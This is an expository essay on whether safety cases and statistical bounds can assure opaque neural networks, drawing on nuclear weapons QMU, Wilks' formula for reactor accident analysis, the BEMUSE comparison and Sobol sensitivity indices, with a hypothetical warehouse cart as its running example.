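# Can safety arguments bound the behaviour of models that cannot be explained?

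## What does a safety argument claim, and when is a model unexplained?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft, cars and health care, and revise them until the system leaves service. A widely quoted definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS, 2024), says the argument must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe for a given application in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Since 2024, interest has spread to the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute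 has a research programme on them.

The engineers who write a reactor's safety case can usually explain how each critical part works. Nobody can yet do this for a large neural network. Such a network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training procedure sets. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the internal workings of these networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." A model is opaque if people can observe its outputs, and perhaps read its weights, but cannot explain why it behaves as it does. But engineers certify some systems partly by bounding how far or how often they can go wrong. Whether they can do the same for opaque models depends a good deal on what the bound limits.

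### Claims, argument and evidence

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a safety case as a hierarchy of claims. A claim is a statement that the system or its surroundings have some property. Evidence consists of observations, measurements or experiments. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the lowest claims, and those claims to the one at the top.

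Take an imaginary warehouse cart that uses a neural network to judge how far away people are. The top claim might be that, in this warehouse, the cart fails to order its brakes on in time for a person in at most one encounter in a million. An engineer could break that into subclaims:

- The network misjudges the distance by more than one metre in at most one encounter in a thousand.
- A laser scanner with its own line to the brakes misses a person in at most one encounter in a thousand.
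- The network and the scanner fail independently of each other.
- The cart keeps enough distance that an error below one metre still leaves room to stop.
- The warehouse stays within the conditions that the tests covered.

Test logs and braking measurements can support several of these lines separately. The top figure is one in a thousand multiplied by one in a thousand, which is valid only if the third subclaim is true. A cloud of steam that blocks the camera and the scanner at the same time would make the multiplication invalid, however good the two sets of test results were.

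Feakins and colleagues find this connecting step missing from some of the AI work. In one published framework for frontier models, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument linking the two. They also object that AI safety cases start too late. Aerospace engineers call a system safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, with testing as one step among many, whereas much of the AI literature infers safety from a failure to find problems in the finished model. The comparison is fair but harder to act on than it looks, because a developer can record every decision about data and training and still not know what the training produced.

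Bounds are part of this tradition. For Bloomfield and Rushby, assurance requires "a rationally justified claim that failures will not exceed some bound". Risk is the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency, so an engineer who treats the severity as fixed can limit the risk by limiting the frequency. The disagreement is about how to justify the limit. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that testing alone cannot justify it at the failure rates aviation demands, and that engineers also need a near-complete understanding of how the system works.

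They make the system the subject of the safety case, as does *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), which favours a whole-system approach. In the warehouse, the system is the cart. The network appears in one subclaim, and how strong that subclaim needs to be depends on everything around the network.

### Average, probability and worst case

"The network is accurate to within a metre" could mean at least three different things. To separate them, suppose the cart's network has a single input, the brightness of the scene, from 0 (dark) to 1 (full light), with every value equally likely. Its distance estimate is off by 4 centimetres at almost every brightness, but by 5 metres within one narrow band of width *w*.

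A claim about average performance limits the mean error, for example to 10 centimetres. Here the mean error in metres is 0.04 × (1 − *w*) + 5 × *w*. A claim about failure probability limits the chance that an input drawn from a stated distribution produces an unacceptable output. If any error above one metre is unacceptable, that chance is *w*, and the limit might be one in a thousand. A worst-case bound is a limit that holds for every input in a stated set, however improbable. An example is a limit of one metre on the error at every brightness from 0 to 1.

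| Width of the bad band | Mean error (limit 0.10 m) | Failure probability (limit 0.001) | Largest error (limit 1 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 m: holds | 0.01: fails | 5 m: fails |
| 0.0001 | 0.04 m: holds | 0.0001: holds | 5 m: fails |
| no band | 0.04 m: holds | 0: holds | 0.04 m: holds |

With a band of one hundredth, the network has a respectable average error but fails ten times too often. If the band narrows to one ten-thousandth, the network meets the probability limit but is still wrong by 5 metres at some brightness that a real camera could encounter. Even a failure probability of zero would not rule out such an error, because the band could shrink to a single brightness value, which has probability zero under a continuous distribution.

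The claims in the table cannot simply be ranked by strength. A proof that the error never exceeds one metre also shows that the failure probability is zero under any distribution on the same set, but it does not show that the mean error is within its limit. A network that is wrong by 90 centimetres at every brightness satisfies the worst-case bound but badly fails the limit on the mean.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) expresses these ideas mathematically for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. Let *h* be the model, *x* an input, *y* its correct label and ℓ a measure of how bad an answer is. Average performance is E[ℓ(h(x), y)], the expected loss over the data. The worst-case measure adds a small disturbance δ from a permitted set, such as a slight change to each pixel of an image. It is E[sup ℓ(h(x + δ), y)], where "sup" is the smallest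 upper limit on the loss over all permitted δ. The intermediate measure uses the smallest limit that holds after excluding a fraction ρ of the disturbances.

The outer E in the worst-case formula averages the worst case *around each example* over the examples. A classifier with a good score may therefore still fail badly near a particular image, and the score gives no guarantee for images far from the data.

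Researchers disagree about which kind of claim to ask for. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) argues that engineers should ask for robustness with probability at least 1 − ε rather than on every input, because real inputs come from distributions that nobody has designed to cause failure, and practical networks are unlikely to be robust on every input. Robey and colleagues add that a few rare events account for a disproportionate share of the drawbacks of worst-case training. When they required robustness to 99% of disturbances on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, their training method beat every alternative they tried by six percentage points.

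This seems right for the cart, since nobody adjusts the warehouse lights to fool it. It is much less convincing for a chatbot whose users search for wording that makes it misbehave. A failure that was rare in last month's traffic can become common as soon as one of them publishes a prompt that causes it.

### The conditions attached to a claim

Any such claim refers to a set of inputs or a distribution over them. The operational domain is the set of inputs and conditions for which a system is certified. For the cart, it might be brightness from 0 to 1, a clean lens, a dry floor and a load under 200 kilograms.

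Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs engineers based their claim on and the inputs the system receives in use. Suppose the network has the narrower band, one ten-thousandth wide, and so passes the probability limit. The warehouse then adds a night shift, which accounts for a tenth of all encounters, under lamps whose steady brightness happens to fall inside the band. The failure probability rises from one in ten thousand to about one in ten, and the mean error from 4 centimetres to 54. The network has not changed, and every input is still inside the operational domain.

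If the engineers had instead proved a worst-case bound for all brightness values from 0 to 1, it would still have held under the new lamps. But it would not have covered sunlight through an open loading door, which has a brightness of 1.3.

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, list assumptions that ordinary accuracy figures depend on but engineers seldom state: plentiful and representative data, no shift between calibration and use, no tampering with the inputs, and working hardware. They argue that these assumptions tend to fail together where the stakes are highest. Their example is a damage-assessment system that encounters an unfamiliar kind of disaster while relying on a broken sensor. A guarantee that covers each problem separately may not hold when they occur together.

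Bloomfield and Rushby likewise count assumptions about the environment among the most difficult and fault-prone parts of engineering conventional systems. For a public chatbot, the domain includes almost any text a person can type, and it is unclear what distribution over that text an engineer could defend.

A bound can also be vacuous, meaning true but useless. If the warehouse is 40 metres long and no estimate can exceed that length, a proof that the cart's error is at most 40 metres is correct but rules nothing out. A bound of 1 on the probability of failure is also vacuous, because it holds for every system. When a method yields a sound bound for a neural network, someone still has to compare it with the error the application can tolerate.

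### Access and explanation

People use "black box" for two conditions that can occur separately. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) describes a black box as either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or a function that its owner keeps secret.

Secrecy is a matter of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) divides access into grades. An auditor with black-box access can choose inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind a model's choice of words. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the weights and the intermediate values the network computes, and retrain the network. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.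 None of these grades guarantees a mechanistic explanation, meaning a step-by-step account of how a model's parts produce its output that is accurate enough to predict that output.

American courts use COMPAS, a commercial score, in bail and parole decisions. Outsiders cannot inspect its formula because it is proprietary, but that is no evidence that its owner could not explain it. It is also unclear that the formula needs to be complex, since Rudin reports that three explicit rules, using only a person's age and number of past crimes, predict rearrest about equally well.

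Conversely, researchers can have full access to a network's internals without agreeing on an explanation, even when the network has learned only small pieces of abstract algebra. Barez and colleagues recount that one team explained such networks in 2023 using representation theory, a branch of mathematics. In 2024 another team judged that account incomplete and proposed a different algorithm. A 2025 analysis found both accounts incomplete and offered a broader one. Large language models with public weights are also fully accessible but lack an agreed explanation, and they are vastly larger.

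The distinction matters because some bounds require access to a model but no explanation of it. For certain properties, a computer can use a network's weights to prove that its output stays within a limit, even if no person understands the network. Statistical testing needs even less access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access as the minimum in any audit, partly because the results accurately reflect how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that an auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. Both points seem correct. An observed output is solid evidence of how the system responds to that input, but it may not show how the system responds to inputs nobody tried.

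### Three positions on opaque models

One position is that a sound bound is enough. Barez and colleagues ask whether people who care only about safety still need to understand the mechanism if they can guarantee safety by some other route. They report no consensus, and expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable in the near term. The view that a bound is enough depends on having bounds that are both sound and non-vacuous for deployed models.

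Others hold that strong assurance requires an explanation of how the model works. Shakhovska and colleagues prove that two models can score the same on every measure of accuracy and confidence taken from the certification data but behave differently when conditions change. The internal evidence they call for is mainly a map of how strongly the output responds to each input, so their theorem supports looking inside a model more directly than it supports requiring a full explanation.

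Bloomfield and Rushby take a third view, that a safety argument should depend little on an opaque component. They think it is infeasible at present to understand machine learning as well as classical assurance requires, and would base most of the safety case on simpler systems that guard the opaque one. The cart's safety case would then rely more on the laser scanner and less on the network. This approach is harder for a self-driving car, because a guard that has to recognise other vehicles may need a neural network of its own.

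## How do nuclear engineers certify what they cannot test in full?

Nuclear engineers have to certify some systems that they cannot fully test. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, and no operator will break the largest cooling pipe of a working power reactor to measure how hot the fuel gets. In both cases engineers run computer simulations, known in the field as codes, and estimate how large the codes' errors could be. This is uncertainty quantification (UQ), the practice of stating how uncertain a model's output is and which inputs or assumptions cause the uncertainty. UQ is an obvious precedent for anyone who hopes to certify an opaque AI model with a bound, so it matters how much the engineers already knew about the systems they were certifying.

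### Margins and uncertainties in nuclear weapons

The United States carried out about 1,000 nuclear tests before it stopped. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, most of them measured broad results such as the total energy released, and few collected data on the uncertainty about a particular part. The weapons laboratories can still test many components separately, but parts of the explosive package work only under conditions that require a nuclear explosion. In 2001 Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the two laboratories that design the explosive package, began to develop a common method for assessing weapons without nuclear tests, called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU).

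Experts start with a watch list of the factors most critical to a weapon's operation. For each factor, they define a performance gate, the range within which some quantity must fall for the weapon to work. They then estimate the margin, M, which is the distance between the expected value and the point of failure, and the uncertainty, U, in that distance.

The need for gates comes from a weakness in ordinary error analysis, as Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005), in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, explain. They were writing for JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. Engineers usually estimate the uncertainty in an output R by combining the contributions of its inputs. If the inputs vary independently, the custom is to square the contributions, add the squares and take the square root. A more conservative method adds the contributions themselves:

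δR = |∂R/∂x₁| δx₁ + … + |∂R/∂xₙ| δxₙ

Here δxᵢ is the uncertainty in input i, and ∂R/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes with that input. With either method, the estimate is accurate only where the output changes smoothly, and it fails near a "cliff", where a small change in an input makes the output collapse. Their example is a petrol engine. A slightly weaker spark makes almost no difference to the energy released, until the spark is too weak to light the fuel.

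Suppose an engine's spark delivers an estimated 50 millijoules and the fuel needs an estimated 30 to ignite. The spark might be up to 5 millijoules weaker than estimated, and the fuel might need up to 3 more. The margin is M = 50 − 30 = 20, the uncertainty is U = 5 + 3 = 8, and M/U = 2.5. If both errors occur together at their largest, the spark still delivers 45 millijoules and the fuel needs 33, which leaves a surplus of M − U = 12. There is a surplus in this worst case whenever M/U is above 1.

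These definitions come from the National Research Council's *Use of the QMU Methodology*, a chapter of a study that Congress requested. Eardley and colleagues define the margin as what remains after subtracting U, which gives the same engine M = 12 and a ratio of 1.5. Anyone comparing published ratios has to check which definition the writer used.

The assurance a ratio gives depends on what U stands for. If 5 and 3 are absolute limits, the engine always fires. If U is one standard deviation of a normal distribution, a ratio of 2 in the convention used by Eardley and colleagues puts the threshold three standard deviations below the expected value. They calculate that this gives better than 99.8% assurance. But some distributions have long tails, which they describe as the chance that something is broken. If U is the half-width of a Lorentzian distribution, a bell-shaped curve with much heavier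 tails, a threshold three half-widths below the expected value leaves about a one in ten chance of failure. There are too few data on the nuclear components of a weapon to tell which distribution applies, so the laboratories rely on simulation and expert judgement. Mathematicians later devised a certification method based on McDiarmid's inequality to give QMU a rigorous basis.

### How much of the uncertainty had the laboratories quantified?

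Eardley and colleagues found QMU "highly promising" but unfinished. For most of the failure modes the laboratories had studied, the ratio of margin to uncertainty (M/U) was between 2 and 10. One component had an unsatisfactory ratio, which a design change was expected to raise while slightly compromising another part of the weapon. QMU was evidently useful for finding weak points, but it could not show that the list of failure modes was complete.

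A year later GAO found that the laboratories did not agree on how to apply the method. Their 2003 founding paper required margins to exceed uncertainties "significantly" but did not define the word. Los Alamos and Livermore combined individual uncertainties in different ways, and Livermore officials said the scientific support for their way was limited. Livermore calculated a single ratio for a key failure mode of one warhead, but Los Alamos preferred not to, partly because its customers might think the method was more formal than it was.

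Neither laboratory tried to calculate the probability that a whole explosive package would work. An advisory council had seen no evidence of a method for this, even in principle. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the federal agency responsible for the weapons, said QMU was 10 percent complete at the end of fiscal year 2004, but its officials could not show GAO how they measured progress. The agency objected that it had already implemented QMU effectively and that GAO gave it too little credit.

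The National Research Council's committee judged QMU "sound and valuable" but was most critical of how the laboratories estimated uncertainty, the U in QMU. The laboratories had put much of their effort into varying a code's input parameters and recording how much the output changed, which captures only one of several sources of error. The codes also omit some physical processes and represent others crudely, and even the largest supercomputers could not run the best physics models to full numerical accuracy. In practice the laboratories did not estimate discretisation error, which arises because a code divides space and time into finite steps, or the error from processes too small for those steps to capture.

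The input distributions were also weak, because in the work presented to the committee every value in an input's range was equally likely. This made it unclear what the shape of the output distribution meant. Adding more uncertain inputs would almost certainly have widened that distribution.

The National Research Council's *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review*, another chapter of the study, reports that in the 2007 assessment the laboratories explicitly applied the method to only one performance measure per warhead, the one they assumed to be most important. A representative of Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear components, described it as "one percent QMU-ized" that summer, and a senior manager there called uncertainty quantification a goal rather than a reality. The method still helped Los Alamos make two design changes to increase the margin in one warhead and close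 an investigation that had been open for nine years.

The committee also gave an example of how the same 90% figure can describe two different situations. In the first, loose manufacturing means that only 90% of devices work. In the second, all the devices are practically identical, and the designers are 90% confident that they all work. Using two devices raises the chance of at least one success to 99% in the first case but leaves it at 90% in the second. A widely deployed AI model seems closer to the second case, since every copy has the same weights.

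Eardley and colleagues suggested a cruder check that tests the experts themselves. After informal conversations at the laboratories, they estimated that about 24 of nearly 1,200 American nuclear tests (a higher count than GAO's), or 2%, had confounded the people who planned them. Calculating this rate requires only a record of what the experts predicted and what happened, and no physics.

### Reactor accidents and the 59 runs

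The fuel in a power reactor sits inside thin metal tubes called cladding. If a large pipe breaks, cooling water escapes and the cladding heats up until emergency systems refill the core. Under US regulations, the calculated peak cladding temperature must not exceed 2,200°F (about 1,204°C) at any plant, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Safety Temperature Calculations* points out.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, lets an operator calculate that temperature with either a prescribed set of modelling features or a realistic model. An operator who chooses the realistic model must compare it with experiments, estimate its uncertainty, and show "a high level of probability" that the result stays within the limits (eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations). Engineers call this best-estimate-plus-uncertainty analysis. Pilch, Trucano and Helton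 (2006), in *Ideas Underlying Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, make the same combination of best estimate and uncertainty the core of QMU at Sandia.

Part of the appeal of the best-estimate plus uncertainty approach is that it avoids assuming the worst about every input at once. In *Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainty Approaches to Dose Analysis*, industry slides responding to the regulator's guidance, Broadbent, Sarikaya and Pimentel (2024) argue that combining worst-case assumptions can exaggerate the danger. They propose extending the approach from cladding temperatures to radiation doses.

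A common reading of "high probability" is the 95/95 criterion, which requires analysts to find a temperature and show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible outcomes stay below it. They need the confidence level because they see only a sample of the outcomes, which may be unrepresentative.

Many analysts meet the criterion with a formula that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1942. They proceed as follows:

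1. Give every uncertain input, such as the heat conductivity of the fuel, a probability distribution.
2. Draw one value for each input at random, run the code and record the peak temperature.
3. Repeat this *n* times and take the highest temperature as the bound.

To see how large *n* must be, let T be the true 95th percentile, the temperature that 95% of all possible runs stay below. Each run stays below T with probability 0.95. The highest of *n* independent results falls short of T only if every run stays below it, which has probability 0.95ⁿ. The confidence that the bound is high enough is therefore 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This is 0.949 with 58 runs, just under the target, and about 0.9515 with 59, so 59 is the smallest number that works.

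Glaeser, D'Auria and colleagues (2011) point out in *Main Results of the OECD Best Estimate Methods, Uncertainty and Sensitivity Evaluation* that the required number of runs depends only on the chosen percentile and confidence, not on the number of inputs. A code with five thousand uncertain inputs needs the same 59 runs as a code with five. This makes the method attractive for anyone working with images or text, which have many inputs.

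The bound is usually too high, though. Hallee and Metzroth (2017) of Idaho National Laboratory, in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested the formula against a normal distribution, whose 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. With 59 runs, the estimate was 2.313, which is 40.6% too high. Analysts can reduce the overshoot by doing more runs and using a lower-ranked result. The last column below applies the figures to an imaginary reactor with a mean peak temperature of 900°C and a standard deviation of 50°C.

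| Runs | Result used as the bound | Estimate in standard deviations (true value 1.645) | Overshoot | Imaginary reactor (true value 982°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | highest | 2.313 | 40.6% | 1,016°C |
| 93 | second highest | 2.115 | 28.6% | 1,006°C |
| 153 | fourth highest | 1.989 | 20.9% | 999°C |

The percentages are relative to the distance from the mean, so 40.6% is only 34 degrees here. Hallee and Metzroth recommended 153 runs for their laboratory's safety analyses, as a reasonable compromise between accuracy and computing time. The bound usually overshoots the true percentile, but about one set of 59 runs in twenty produces a bound below it, and the analysts cannot tell from the results whether theirs is one of them.

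### When different teams analyse the same accident

Wilks' formula takes the code and the input distributions as given. Between 2004 and 2010, an international exercise called BEMUSE compared the results when different expert teams supplied them. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *BEMUSE Phase VI Report* (2011) explains that engineers can judge the codes only against experiments in small-scale facilities, because plants do not provide suitable measurements of accidents.

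The teams began with one of those experiments, a simulated pipe break in a test facility with a nuclear core. Ten teams calculated uncertainty bands, each choosing its own uncertain inputs. Glaeser and colleagues report that the 95/95 upper bounds, which an engineer would compare with the legal limit, differed by up to 150 degrees for the first temperature peak and 200 for the second. For each peak, nine of the ten bands contained the measured temperature.

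The teams did worse at bounding when the emergency tanks began to inject water. Four of the ten set their upper bound too early, and a fifth team's bound only just reached the measured time. They missed even though they were re-analysing an old experiment with a known result.

The exercise then moved to a full-size plant, Zion in Illinois, which had closed in 1998. To reduce the disagreement, the organisers recommended a common list of uncertain inputs, with a range and a distribution for each. The fourteen groups' best estimates of the peak temperature still ranged from 1,185 to 1,326 kelvin, a spread of 141 degrees, and their uncertainty bands all overlapped only between 1,221 and 1,238 kelvin. The highest best estimate was about 150 degrees below the US limit, a margin only slightly larger than the spread between the groups.

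Some of the spread has simple causes. Three groups used only the recommended inputs and left out the uncertainty in the code's own physical models. *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis for a Nuclear Power Plant Large Break Loss* (Reventos, Glaeser and colleagues, 2011) reports that the spread also depended strongly on how closely each group followed the recommended procedures. Glaeser and colleagues also found that some participants had used expert judgement to set the ranges for important inputs and made them too narrow.

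They nevertheless consider the methods mature enough for licensing, and argue that nobody should expect 14 calculations to produce the same answer. They recommend 150 to 200 runs where the bound comes close to the limit. That is sensible, but extra runs only reduce the sampling error. Most of the disagreement seems to have come from ranges that were too narrow and codes that were wrong, which extra runs cannot fix.

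The University of Pisa team avoided the choice of inputs by extrapolating to the new case from past differences between code predictions and experiments at various scales. This method comes closest to treating the code as opaque, since it uses only the record of the code's errors. Its band for the injection time was 15.5 seconds wide, while the other teams' bands were between 0.7 and 5.1 seconds. The method also needs many relevant experiments and cannot identify the source of an error.

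### Did the bounds replace an explanation?

Nuclear engineers could mostly explain the models they certified. Reactor codes solve approximate versions of the equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy, and engineers have checked them against decades of experiments on separate effects and on scaled-down plants. An uncertain input in such a code has a physical meaning. The organisers of BEMUSE could propose that the conductivity of uranium oxide fuel is known to within 10% at temperatures below 2,000 kelvin, and another engineer could dispute the figure by measuring the conductivity. When the analysis ranked fuel conductivity among the most influential inputs, Glaeser and colleagues could explain that it governs how quickly stored heat leaves the fuel. Uncertainty quantification measured the gaps in an explanation that engineers already had. Engineers have no comparable way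 to argue about the plausible range of a single weight in a neural network.

GAO notes that the United States still has no complete set of equations linking a nuclear weapon's explosion to first principles. The codes contain four "knobs", adjustable parameters that stand in for physics nobody fully understands, and the laboratories set them to match past tests. The National Research Council calls the knobs, taken together, the largest gap in scientific understanding of the explosive process. The laboratories still assessed the stockpile every year. This counts against a strict version of the view that assurance needs a full explanation, though the laboratories' understanding probably falls short of the near-complete understanding that Bloomfield and Rushby ask for.

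But there are few knobs, the rest of the model is largely physical, and the knobs can be fitted to real explosions. Even then, the committee could not say how accurate a simulation would be for an experiment not yet done, or how to judge whether a new case is close enough to the old ones. The National Research Council's *Summary* of the study says a new warhead could in principle be certified without nuclear tests if its design is sufficiently "close" to tested designs, and asks the laboratories to find ways to quantify closeness. Eardley and colleagues also did not want to leave the knobs as they were, and advised the laboratories to find the causes of an uncertainty as well as limit its consequences.

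Someone who favours bounds can reasonably reply that Wilks' formula requires no knowledge of the code. Its derivation does not rely on conservation laws. It requires independent random draws and a numerical output from each run, which a neural network can produce as easily as a reactor code can.

This is correct, but the 59 runs support only a statement about the code's output under the input distributions that the analysts assumed. If the code omits some physical process, all 59 runs omit it. Glaeser and colleagues accept that an uncertainty analysis may not compensate for deficiencies in the code, and Pilch and colleagues write that QMU cannot meet its purpose if the simulation is not credible. The physics and the experiments, rather than the runs, gave engineers reason to think a statement about the code was also roughly true of the reactor.

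AI developers are better off than nuclear engineers in one respect, because they can test the same neural network that they will deploy and don't need a faithful simulation of it. They still have to draw test inputs from the distribution that the network will receive in use, and they have to be able to recognise bad outputs.

The guarantee can also be too weak to cover rare failures. In the warehouse cart example, the bad band of brightness is one ten-thousandth wide, so a set of 59 random trials would miss it in more than 99 out of 100 attempts. The engineers would then report with 95% confidence that at least 95% of encounters have an error of no more than 4 centimetres. The report would be correct, but it would not help a person standing in front of the cart when the light falls within the band. A useful limit on failures that rare requires a far larger sample.

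## What do Sobol indices measure, and what do they leave unbounded?

Wilks' formula gives a bound on a code's output without showing which inputs cause the spread. Engineers find those inputs with sensitivity analysis. Its most common form divides the variance of the output (the average squared distance from the mean) among the inputs. A Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, is the share of that variance due to one input, either alone or with all its interactions. An analyst can estimate the index with only black-box access, but it is much less useful for bounding very rare failures.

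### Dividing up the variance

Let f be a model whose d inputs vary independently of each other. If its output has a finite variance, f is the sum of a constant, a term for each input, a term for each pair, and so on up to a term for all the inputs together:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁₂…d(x₁, …, x_d)

The constant f₀ is the mean output. The term for input i is fᵢ = E[f | xᵢ] − f₀, which is how far the average output moves from the mean once xᵢ is known. The term for a pair is fᵢⱼ = E[f | xᵢ, xⱼ] − fᵢ − fⱼ − f₀, which is the interaction, the part of the joint effect that the two separate effects leave out. Terms for larger groups follow the same pattern.

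Each term averages to zero over any one of its own inputs. Any two different terms have at least one input that appears in only one of them, and averaging over that input makes the mean of their product zero. So if an analyst squares f − f₀ and takes the average, the cross-products vanish and only the variances of the terms remain:

Var(f) = Σ Vᵢ + Σ Vᵢⱼ + … + V₁₂…d

The first-order index of input i is Sᵢ = Vᵢ / Var(f), the share of the variance due to that input alone. The total index Tᵢ also includes every interaction involving that input. It equals E[Var(f | all inputs except xᵢ)] / Var(f), the average share of the variance that remains when only xᵢ is unknown.

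Suppose the warehouse cart's distance error depends only on whether the lens is dirty and whether the person wears dark clothes. Each condition holds in half of all encounters, independently of the other.

| Lens | Clothes | Error |
|---|---|---|
| clean | light | 0 cm |
| clean | dark | 0 cm |
| dirty | light | 2 cm |
| dirty | dark | 6 cm |

The mean error is 2 and the variance is (4 + 4 + 0 + 16) / 4 = 6. The average error is 0 with a clean lens and 4 with a dirty one, so the lens alone contributes 4 to the variance. The average error is 1 with light clothes and 3 with dark ones, so the clothes alone contribute 1. The remaining 1 comes from the interaction, because dark clothes increase the error only when the lens is dirty. The lens has a first-order index of 4/6 and a total index of 5/6, and the clothes have 1/6 and 2/6. The total indices add up to more than 1 because both include the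 interaction.

### Estimating the indices from model runs

The number of variance components is 2^d − 1. For an image of 784 pixels that is more than 10²³⁶, as Hoyt and Owen (2020) point out in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*. Nobody could compute them all, but an estimator that Jansen published in 1999 gives the total indices without computing any of them:

Tᵢ × Var(f) = ½ E[(f(x) − f(x′))²]

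Here x′ is x with input i redrawn at random. The factor of one half appears because the mean squared difference between two independent draws of the same quantity is twice its variance. In the cart example, redrawing the clothes changes nothing when the lens is clean. When the lens is dirty, the redraw changes the error by 4 half of the time. The mean squared change is therefore ½ × ½ × 16 = 4. Half of that is 2, and dividing by the total variance of 6 gives 2/6, the total index found above.

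The number of runs needed depends on how many the analyst can reuse. With N pairs for each of d inputs, drawing every pair afresh takes 2Nd runs. Comparing each of N starting points with d altered copies takes N(d + 1). Winding stairs, which changes one input after another without returning to the starting point, takes Nd + 1. Hoyt and Owen found that reuse can make the estimates worse, because one extreme output distorts the estimates for many inputs. For their image classifier, a version of winding stairs was the best of the three schemes. A standard design that estimates both first-order and total indices takes N(d + 2) runs.

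The total indices add up to the mean dimension, which is the average number of inputs acting together, weighted by the variance each combination explains. This is because an interaction among three inputs, for example, is counted in three total indices. The cart's error has a mean dimension of 5/6 + 2/6, or about 1.17. The mean dimension is 1 for a function that only adds up separate effects, and d for one that consists entirely of an interaction among all d inputs.

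### What the indices show about image classifiers

Hoyt and Owen measured the mean dimension of a network that recognises handwritten digits from 784 pixels, with 98.5% accuracy on 10,000 test images. The network computes a raw score for each digit, and a final step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The mean dimension of the raw scores was between 1.35 and about 2 for all 13 ways of drawing random pixels that they used. This is surprisingly low for such a complicated function, and they conclude that there cannot be any meaningfully large interactions of 100 or more pixels.

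This is true of large shares of variance. If the mean dimension is 2, such high-order interactions can account for at most about 1% of the variance, since a larger share would push the average above 2. But a rare failure could easily fit within that 1%, and the paper allows for a few large high-order interactions that do not dominate.

The probabilities showed much more interaction between inputs than the raw scores did, because softmax exponentiates the scores, which turns sums into products. Most of the mean dimensions after this step were between 3 and 20, and the highest credible value was about 36. Two estimates, 936 and 4,109, were impossible, because no function of 784 inputs can have a mean dimension above 784. On images of random noise, the probability of the digit 1 hardly varied, so the calculation divided by a variance close to zero. The same problem could arise in safety work,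 where the output of interest might be the probability of a harmful answer, which a good model would also keep almost constant.

Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo (2022), in *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*, compared three well-known designs trained on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs.

| Network | Mean dimension | Test images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 2.97 | 29.6% |
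| DenseNet-121 | 5.55 | 21.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 7.91 | 19.2% |

All three values are far below the 3,072 numbers in each photograph. Within the ResNet family, the mean dimension rose with depth up to about 50 layers and then levelled off. These figures cannot be compared directly with those for the digits, because Hahn and colleagues counted interactions among uncorrelated combinations of pixels. They also studied a different output, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class.

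A low mean dimension is also weak evidence that training has produced a simple function, because an untrained network with random weights and 200 inputs had a mean dimension of 1.86 in the same study.

Analysts can also use the indices to find which parts of a single image mattered. In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) divide an image into an 11 × 11 grid and fade the 121 regions towards black by random amounts. They then compute each region's total index from the changes in the network's answer. With N = 32, this takes 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 runs per image, about half as many as the leading black-box method of the time needed.

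They tested the resulting maps by deleting the most important pixels first and recording how quickly the network's score fell, where a lower result is better. On one standard network, the Sobol maps scored 0.121, compared with 0.123 for the best method with access to the network's internals and 0.235 for random deletion. The maps evidently find regions that the network relies on. But they divide up only the variance among faded copies of one picture, so an index of zero for the background doesn't show that a different background would have no effect.

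### Recent work on language models

Replacing one word of a sentence is harder than replacing one pixel of an image, because most replacements produce nonsense. Fel and colleagues tried deleting words instead, to explain how a language model called BERT judged film reviews. Their Sobol indices did worse than removing one word at a time (0.598 against 0.531, where lower is better). The random masks had removed about half the words on average, often including the ones that mattered. With masks that removed far fewer words, the result improved to 0.527. For the same model and sentences, the quality of the explanations varied considerably with the distribution of inputs the analysts chose.

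Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly compute Sobol indices for something other than individual words. *A Mechanism and Optimization Study on the Impact of Information Density* (2026) tests two models that pick out names in user-written posts. It computes the indices for summary features of the text and finds that information density has the most influence. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) has a related aim but does not use Sobol indices. It treats a model's sensitivity to prompts as structured variance, on the view that arbitrary changes in phrasing should not make the answers vary.

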